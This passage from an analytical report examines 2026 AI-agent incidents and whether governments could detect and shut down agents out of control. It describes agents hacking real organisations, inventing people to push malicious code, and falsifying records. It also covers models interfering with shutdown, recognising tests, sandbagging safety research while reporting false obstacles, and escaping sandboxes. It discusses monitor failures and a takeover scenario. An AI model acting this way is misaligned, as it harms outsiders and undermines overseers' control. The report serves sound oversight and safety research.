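The company searched for further cases twice. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident. The second covered roughly 481 million, of which software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. A useful failure rate would divide the seven bad runs by the number of runs in which a model faced a hard task and had an open route to real systems. The 481 million figure is too broad for this because the search deliberately included many kinds of records,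 including tests unrelated to hacking. A Claude model did much of the checking of other Claude models, but METR has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July and published better figures. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, having deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

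One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single effort, so the number of runs is a better measure than the number of actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These are actual rates, which the rest of the incident record does not provide, but they apply to one challenge in unusually permissive conditions.

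In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody being alert. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped everything within about an hour.

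The agents also influenced one another. One posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that a rival company's agent had left in public. Nobody had set up the two models to cooperate.

Muddled instructions explain part of this. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. UK AISI had also not told the agents what they could use the internet for, although OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were not. But agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so better prompts would probably not have prevented all the misbehaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology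 has asked for more of the prompts from that summer's incidents to be made visible, so that outsiders can tell whether a model's behaviour was its own or the result of badly written limits.

### Would other models have done the same?

UK AISI then ran controlled experiments in which another AI model simulated the internet and nothing could reach a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) first replayed the incident from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They edited the agent's notes on its earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 said when asked that going ahead would harm a real person, but it went ahead in every run. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

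This gap between answers and actions weakens any evidence from interviewing a model. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o about curing cancer, for instance, produced sensible moral reasons, and so did questioning Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and attacking an uninvolved outsider offered a way forward. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

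| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 is an outlier here, as it was in Anthropic's own replays of the incident. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The ranking is probably the most dependable result, since every model faced the same challenges.

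The low figures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 usually held back because of practical obstacles rather than because the attack was wrong, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The newer Claude models mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may behave better, or they may just be better at recognising a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which.

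GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which was true. It might act with more restraint if it believed that the people were real, so the 32% figure could be too high. But the Mythos 5 incidents are a reason not to dismiss the figure, because that model also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real.

### Telling a model to allow its own shutdown

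One of Bouke's 22 cases was a deliberate test of whether models let people switch them off. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI basic maths problems. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. Palisade ran each condition 100 times and counted the runs in which a model interfered with the shutdown.

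In one condition, Palisade's prompt asked the model to allow itself to be shut down. Import AI (2025) reports that every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied, but OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. When Palisade left out the request, o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs. Because each condition had only 100 runs, o3's true rate of interference after the request could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and a model that complied in every run could still interfere up to about 3% of the time.

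The fall from 79 runs to seven does not fit well with a strong drive to survive, because a polite request does not make survival less useful. It fits better with persistence learned in training. The seven remaining runs are more troubling, but every shutdown came in the middle of a task. Researchers would need to test a shutdown after the last problem to distinguish persistence at the task from a plan to stay on.

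Critics mostly blamed the instructions. A reader commenting on Palisade's post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* noted that the prompt always gave the maths first and then mentioned shutdown as an exception, so a model might be giving more weight to its main job. Palisade had tried firmer wordings, including one that said allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Palisade reported that clearer instructions reduced the interference, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still interfered.

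Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later tested thirteen models, including the newer GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The results varied enormously with the model and the wording, and in the worst combination a model interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence *against* widespread resistance. It separates three claims: that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, that future ones probably will unless developers intervene, and that future ones will do so even when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim fairly well, lend some support to the second, and hardly bear on the third, since only a few arithmetic problems were at stake for the models.

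Unclear instructions are little comfort as an explanation to someone trying to stop a network, because officials in an emergency will also write orders in a hurry, and those orders will conflict with the agents' original instructions. The incidents of 2026 are slightly reassuring. One agent tried repeatedly to quit, and no agent clearly resisted its operators' attempts to end its run, though in most of the incidents nobody tried to stop the agents until the very end.

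### When agents influence one another

Adding agents can raise the risk even if they never communicate. The agent in the earlier example had a 20% chance of escaping. If ten such agents run independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Bouke warns that agents that don't communicate may still not be independent, because they may share a model, a task or a poorly secured sandbox. If all ten always escaped or failed to escape together, the chance of at least one escaping would still be 20%.

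Communication between agents could raise or lower the risk. An agent can share a leaked password with the others, but it can also share a permitted solution. To find out which effect is larger, Bouke proposes comparing groups of agents that have the same total number of attempts, where only some groups can share what they find. Ten independent agents that never stop and have ten attempts each have an 87% chance of at least one escape, the same as one such agent with 100 attempts. If agents that shared their findings escaped more often than that, sharing would be increasing the risk.

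Seven of the 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents used a channel that nobody had meant to give them, such as a disused public wiki or a file-hosting site. The reports can't show how often this happens, because they cover only groups that did something wrong. Nobody knows how many other groups failed to find such a channel, or found one and did no harm with it. Published tests add little evidence, since only 15 of the 102 that Bouke examined clearly had more than one agent acting.

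In the UK AISI incident, only one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol included unsanctioned actions, and it was the one in which the model picked up another agent's credential. With only one such run, we can't tell whether finding the credential led the model to take those actions or whether the model found it because it was already looking where it shouldn't.

If a government tried to avoid the problem by having one agent serve every hospital, supplier and ministry, instead of letting each run its own, somebody would have to decide how the shared agent should weigh their conflicting interests. The agent would also need access to all their systems, so a single escape could do far more damage. If it reasoned as Mythos 5 did, no other agent would be in a position to disagree with it.

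## Would a government know that it had lost control?

A government will not order a shutdown, warn hospitals or contact other governments about a loss of control until an official believes that something is wrong. Automatic limits, like the trading pauses on stock exchanges, can act without an official, but someone has to decide beforehand what should trigger them. In July 2026, OpenAI could stop its agents once it chose to, but it took more than a week to find out that they had broken into Hugging Face. A government would normally find out even later, because it depends on companies to tell it about their models.

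### What officials get to see

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). In January, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the training threshold, and only OpenAI to meet both, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

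The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. In the statute's text, as CounselStack reproduces it, they have 15 days from *discovering* an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a much stricter deadline of 15 days from the incident itself. Under the statute's wording, a developer doesn't have to report an incident it hasn't noticed, and late detection delays the deadline. For example, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI detected this on 11 August. If the law had covered the case, the report would have been due on 26 August, almost ten weeks after the event.

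California's AI safety law probably did not cover the case, because it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Assembly's analysis puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls. The agents in July arguably used such deception when they tried to falsify their records. But the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and the state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, calls the narrower scope a mistake.

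In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would help people discover a loss of control. But the proposal concerns conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, so it might not cover agents that take over only their own developer's computers.

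Outsiders see less than the state does. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to a digest of the bill from the law firm Sidley. There are no official figures yet, because the Office of Emergency Services is not due to give the legislature its first yearly report until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

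Public institutes provide more independent evidence. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra attacked uninvolved outsiders much less often in UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges once researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Such tests can show how a model tends to behave, but not what thousands of copies are currently doing for a developer or a ministry.

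Intelligence services could fill some of the gaps, for example by finding stolen model weights for sale or unusual traffic on a government network. But they mostly watch foreign states and criminals, and the earliest signs would probably be in a domestic company's private records. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders did little to check. Detection is even harder with open-weight models, because people can modify and run them without anyone monitoring the result.

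### From missile warnings to AI warnings

In a February 2026 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a way to organise these scraps of evidence. American intelligence officers developed the method after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. They distinguished indicators, which are things to watch for, from indications, which are evidence that those things are happening. Fuelling missiles would be an indicator, and a photograph of fuel trucks at a launch site would be an indication.

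For loss of control, the institute lists seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to behave
- manipulating people or other AI systems
- deceiving people
- avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not the new situation, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation
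- drifting gradually away from safe behaviour

Documented indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or indicators becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
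| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied in February. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI at Level 2. Its reasons were that the agents had affected real systems outside the tests and that all the incidents involved the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

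The level is hard to derive from the table. The institute itself found two indicators in the OpenAI case, which is enough for Level 3. In the UK AISI case, where an agent invented people to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, the institute found three indicators, which is one of the conditions for Level 4. The wording does not make clear whether Level 4 requires all its conditions or only some. One could also argue for Level 1, because every agent was taking a test. Level 2 is a reasonable compromise, but another analyst could use the same facts and table to defend any level from 1 to 4.

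Level 2 also does not show that matters got worse over the summer, because by its own criteria the institute could have declared that level before the summer began. An isolated incident in real use is enough for Level 2, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had already described one in February. In 2025, a coding agent wiped a company's live database, then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its user that nobody could restore the data. The researchers counted this as deception, self-preservation and scheming.

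### False alarms and misses

A false alarm, in which the warning level rises although control is no weaker than before, could easily happen because the number of indications depends on how hard people look. UK AISI published the fullest account of its incident, and a method that counts published evidence makes careful institutions look more dangerous than secretive ones. Some of the indicators are also very broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of over 7,700 files. People write insecure code too, and hardly anyone would call that a loss of control.

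A government could miss a loss of control that left the level unchanged. A system that schemed well would leave few signs. Passive loss of control could also go unnoticed. For example, a benefits office, its suppliers and its auditors could all hand their work to agents that do exactly as they are told, until no official can follow or reverse the decisions. This could happen without any of the seven indicators appearing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that control might be lost in ways nobody has foreseen. They also warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used and may act too fast for people to contain them.

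Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if real cases were rare. Suppose a government could check ten million agent runs, of which 100 had escaped control, with software that flags 99% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones. It would find 99 real cases and flag about 100,000 harmless runs, so analysts would open roughly a thousand files for each real case. Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its own records, which left millions of flagged transcripts for Claude to review.

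Weather forecasters can compare their warnings with the weather, but these levels can't yet be checked in the same way because there has been no large-scale loss of control. The institute could still test part of the method now by giving several analysts the same incident reports and seeing whether they independently choose the same level.

### Models that behave for the examiner

Tests are less reliable evidence if a model can recognise them. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that after this training one of them, o3, withheld or distorted relevant information in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have got better at recognising tests. Models withheld or distorted information less often when they identified a situation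 as a test, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites both findings to argue that similar test scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. His worry seems fair, though a model that shows more signs of recognising tests may still not recognise every one.

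Some failures appear only in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model built for long tasks, then paused access after the model failed in ways that the tests before its release had not revealed. In one case, the model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post its results publicly, despite an explicit instruction to post them only on the company's internal chat. A government that had seen only the earlier tests would have had no warning of this.

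Monitoring during use also has gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to evade this monitoring completely (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### Bad work without a refusal

An AI system can undermine oversight by doing poor work. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was strangely unhelpful with safety research. It added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project, on measuring sabotage by AI models, was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI admitting that its monitors did not flag this behaviour as misalignment.

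OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capability work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both.

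IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese report on the study, describes how OpenAI looked for the cause. When researchers left out the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap was still five percentage points. Leaving out those in which it wrote that it would withhold help reduced the gap only to 4.7 points. The gap fell to 0.75 points once they also removed every run in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause.

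OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety work or hiding its abilities. It thinks Astra was most likely being too cautious, since some safety research involves tasks that look suspicious, such as training a model to evade monitors. The gap widened by half when researchers told Astra to be careful, which supports this explanation. Neel Nanda, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that an aligned model would just tell the user that it did not want to help.

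Nanda is right about what matters to an overseer, whatever the motive. If a ministry asked Astra to audit its other agents and got back a thin report, it could not tell whether Astra had held back, found little wrong or lacked the ability to do better. Astra left most of the marking list undone in both versions of the task, so no single failure would have looked suspicious. An overseer would need roughly 500 independent items in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of this size. OpenAI could run that comparison because it had paired tasks, a marking list and an older model that behaved differently. Few ministries have any of these, though a ministry could give some of its audits to a second supplier.

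### A fault, an attack or an AI?

The cause of even an obvious failure may be unclear. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

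AI played an indirect part in the National Security Agency's outage, although no AI system had attacked the agency or escaped anyone's control. Organisations were rushing to repair security flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the outage.

Clusters of outages also happen by chance. If major outages occurred independently at an average of one a week, a week with five or more would come about once every five years. Officials would soon lose people's attention if they treated every such week as an AI emergency, but they would miss a real attack if they always blamed coincidence. Distinguishing an attack from a coincidence takes records from many companies, and the engineers who could supply them are busy restoring service in the first hours, when a decision is most urgent.

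These outages confused people without anyone intending it. Paul Christiano, whose account of slow failure involves misleading measures, considered deliberate confusion in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September but was speaking for himself. He argued that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people would be powerless to stop them.

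In the second lecture, Christiano said that a system that wanted to undermine human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut it down, the system could spread confusion. "It's going to be very unclear what is happening," he said. Ordinary people would not know whether AI had caused the trouble, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI.

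If a government ordered data centres to close a month before an election, the opposition might suspect a plot to silence its campaign, cloud companies might say their machines were working normally, and a rival state might accuse the government of covering up a failed weapon. Each might sincerely believe its own account. The AI system would only have to give each group evidence for what it was already inclined to think. Officials might have no proof they could publish.

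No AI system is known to have done this to a government, and it would need much more political skill than the agents showed in July, when they argued over one another's plans on a message board that investigators later read. But *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Christiano also thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents had no ambition to take over and did not see people as obstacles. If so, an early takeover attempt and an elaborate effort to cheat on a test could leave much the same traces, and investigators would have to work out the agents' aims to tell them apart.

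Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's complaint that companies hold the most important information. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he also expects large parts of AI development to soon become too hard for people to follow, so that they will have to use AI to check other AI. The officials in *AI 2027* end up in this position, and Astra's poor work on safety research is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

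### How much ordinary security catches

A more hopeful argument is that agents have to leave many of the same traces as human hackers. To break into a company's systems, an agent has to use passwords it should not have, contact unfamiliar machines or move data out. Security teams already look for these signs, and can do so without knowing whether a person or a model is responsible. Hugging Face shut out the agents before it knew whose they were, and UK AISI's security team stopped its own incident within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic.

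The summer's tests were also unusually permissive. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that in all the incidents it examined, someone had switched off some of the safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. So better monitoring of tests would probably catch many similar cases earlier.

But these successes depended partly on the victim. Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and the institute doubts that a less well-defended organisation would have done as well. The earliest incident that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and the company found it only by reviewing old records. Somani and colleagues conclude that conventional security tools are essential but may not be enough, especially if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. These tools are also least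 useful where an agent stays within its permissions, because an agent that quietly does a bad audit, for example, produces no unusual traffic.

Somani and colleagues also found that there was no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and that companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a warning. They recommended shared criteria for detection, mandatory reporting and regular drills. California has since made some reporting mandatory. The 24-hour deadline should get the most urgent reports to an authority quickly, but the recipient would still have to decide whether there was an emergency, perhaps from a developer's confused first account.

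## Could a government switch the network off?

Once officials have decided that there is an emergency, they have no single switch that stops the agents, although President Trump has said that we "always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A powerful AI system runs on many computers at once, and a government would have to go through the developers, cloud companies, network operators and power utilities that each control some part of it. In June 2026, the US government made a developer withdraw two models. It would have much more trouble with an agent whose operator refused to help, and it could not recall an open-weight model at all.

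### From an alarm to a power cut

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could turn off the electricity quickly within the law. The paper, from a Brown University group that studies energy policy, lists six steps, from the most precise to the crudest.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
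| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it does, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect the system and cancel its passwords voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts and passwords that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
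| 5. Force others to cut the data centre's network connections | Network companies, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Many private firms must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Each broader step to shut down an agent tends to affect more people who have nothing to do with it. Cancelling a password may stop one agent, while closing a data centre shuts down the systems of every customer in the building.

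Companies already sell tools for the early steps. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and then block the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But it can only hold for credentials the operator knows about, and OpenAI's agents spent much of July collecting credentials that belonged to other people.

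Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might have to cut the power. The developer might be unwilling to act, it might be unable to, the system might have taken over the developer's own monitoring and passwords, or people might not agree in time that anything was wrong. If each had an independent 10% chance of happening, all four would occur together in one emergency in 10,000. But the chances cannot simply be multiplied, because a capable system with the goal of staying on would try to bring about all four by deceiving the people who could stop it and giving them false records.

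Cutting the power may achieve little, because data centres have backup power. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that the data centres served by the substation ran on backup power for several days. A government could stop fuel deliveries for the backup generators, but if it can do that, it can probably also send someone into the building to turn off the machines.

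For this reason, Colgan and colleagues regard a power cut as a weak fallback. They think a court order is the realistic option if the companies will not act voluntarily. Officials must first find the right building, which is difficult. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent can operate from many sites that are smaller and less conspicuous than the one where its model was trained.

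### An agent in a rented data centre

Officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were under threat. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider a less extreme case, in which a moderately dangerous agent runs on machines that someone could identify.

In their example, a developer licenses a frontier model to a medium-sized firm. The firm trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to operate or stop the resulting agent. Over several weeks, the agent gets unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It then starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile, it gives the firm false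 logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

In this example, officials would struggle to get help from anyone. The developer can withdraw its own copies of the model, but this copy runs elsewhere. The firm's logs show nothing wrong, its business makes money, and it might sincerely tell a judge that there had been a mistake. The data centre's operator knows only that a customer with a valid contract is using a lot of electricity. Officials would have to convince one of them with evidence gathered from the victims.

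The example is invented, and no known agent has secretly extorted money from hundreds of organisations for weeks. Parts of it are more realistic. Agents have collected credentials and tried to falsify records, and many companies run licensed or modified models on rented machines. The legal problem would exist even if the agent were much less skilful.

Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis applies only to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. If each court order took two days and the agent could move in six hours, it would be gone each time the police arrived.

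### How fast can a willing company stop?

A developer can act much faster on its own computers, but OpenAI's first serious attempt at an automatic stop failed. On 20 September 2026, one of its research models got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it repaired its safeguards.

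OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November, for tracking and stopping model workloads across the company's research computers. It works because an agent cannot take another step without output from its model. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number is still valid. If a person or a monitoring system has cancelled the number, the model produces nothing more for that job.

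The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that helps the system handle the huge number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If the Control Room service breaks down, the models refuse every request, whereas the silos in *WarGames* would have launched their missiles.

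The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If staff used the full 30 minutes after an alert like September's, the job could run for about 46 minutes after the trouble began, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of that time. OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, which would remove the human delay but also stop some harmless work.

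An automatic shutdown also works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. Anthropic once tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, according to Axios.

OpenAI has since added more barriers. It now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

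CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often anyone has used it. A job's other software may keep running after the model stops responding. So may an ordinary program that an agent had already started on someone else's server, which is one reason Hugging Face would still have had to clean up its own machines in July.

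Control Room covers OpenAI's research. The company has a separate way to take down its public models, which run on more centralised systems. If both work as described, OpenAI has good control over its own copies. A government that wanted a model stopped could achieve most of its aim by asking OpenAI to shut it down, provided the company agreed.

### The order of June 2026

A government can also force a company to act. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which are rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order in June had proposed a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models, and had stated expressly that it did not require a licence. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI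 Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has in practice created a licensing system.

This is the best evidence that a government can quickly take a leading model away from its users. Officials did not need a new law, nor did anyone need to find a building or cut a cable. The withdrawal was also easy to reverse, which matters because officials may hesitate to order something they cannot undo.

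But Anthropic was about the easiest target for a government. It is a well-known American company, it controlled access to the models, and it complied. The models were not resisting anyone, and the order did not involve an agent running on machines that Anthropic could not reach. Cutting off customers also does not stop every copy of a model, because the developer still has the weights.

The order does weaken the common argument that it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of revenue. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument and adds that AI companies have repeatedly found reasons to dismiss warning signs. OpenAI did let a run continue in June after an alert. But companies turn models off when the law compels them, and they sometimes stop work without an order, as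 OpenAI did when it paused in September.

### Copies that nobody can call back

Published weights are hard to take back, as Meta found in 2023. It had shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week. Meta got websites to remove some copies, but people who had already downloaded the files still had them, and new copies kept appearing.

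A government could ban an open-weight model, order large cloud companies not to run it and punish firms that disobeyed. This would probably stop most commercial use, but it would not remove copies from private computers or stop people willing to ignore the ban. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips to run well, which limits how many people can use them on their own machines, but smaller models run on ordinary computers.

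Recalling every copy would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack in July, and in a larger emergency, an open-weight model might be the only kind still available to the people trying to end it.

Copies abroad are a separate problem, even if the weights are secret. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, describes an agent that rents computers from an outside cloud company or uses them without the owner's knowledge. "They can't unplug you," he says of the developers. Such an agent could try to spread by hacking more machines or finding money to rent them. If the machines were in another country, an American official would need help from that country's government, which might first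 want to know what an American AI agent was doing there.

Aguirre's agent would need a copy of its own weights to run independently of its developer. In the July incident, agents could reach many outside machines, but the models still ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them. Keeping weights secure is one of the most useful things a developer can do to make sure a later shutdown would work.

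A more ambitious proposal would put the switch in the hardware. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid operating licence, no matter who had the weights. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to bypass, and the countries with access to the chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them. The mechanism would also not affect chips that people already own.

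### Options of last resort

Some players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons against the agents. In a separate RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines whether this or two other extreme measures could work. He considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread or will spread across the globe and threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government.

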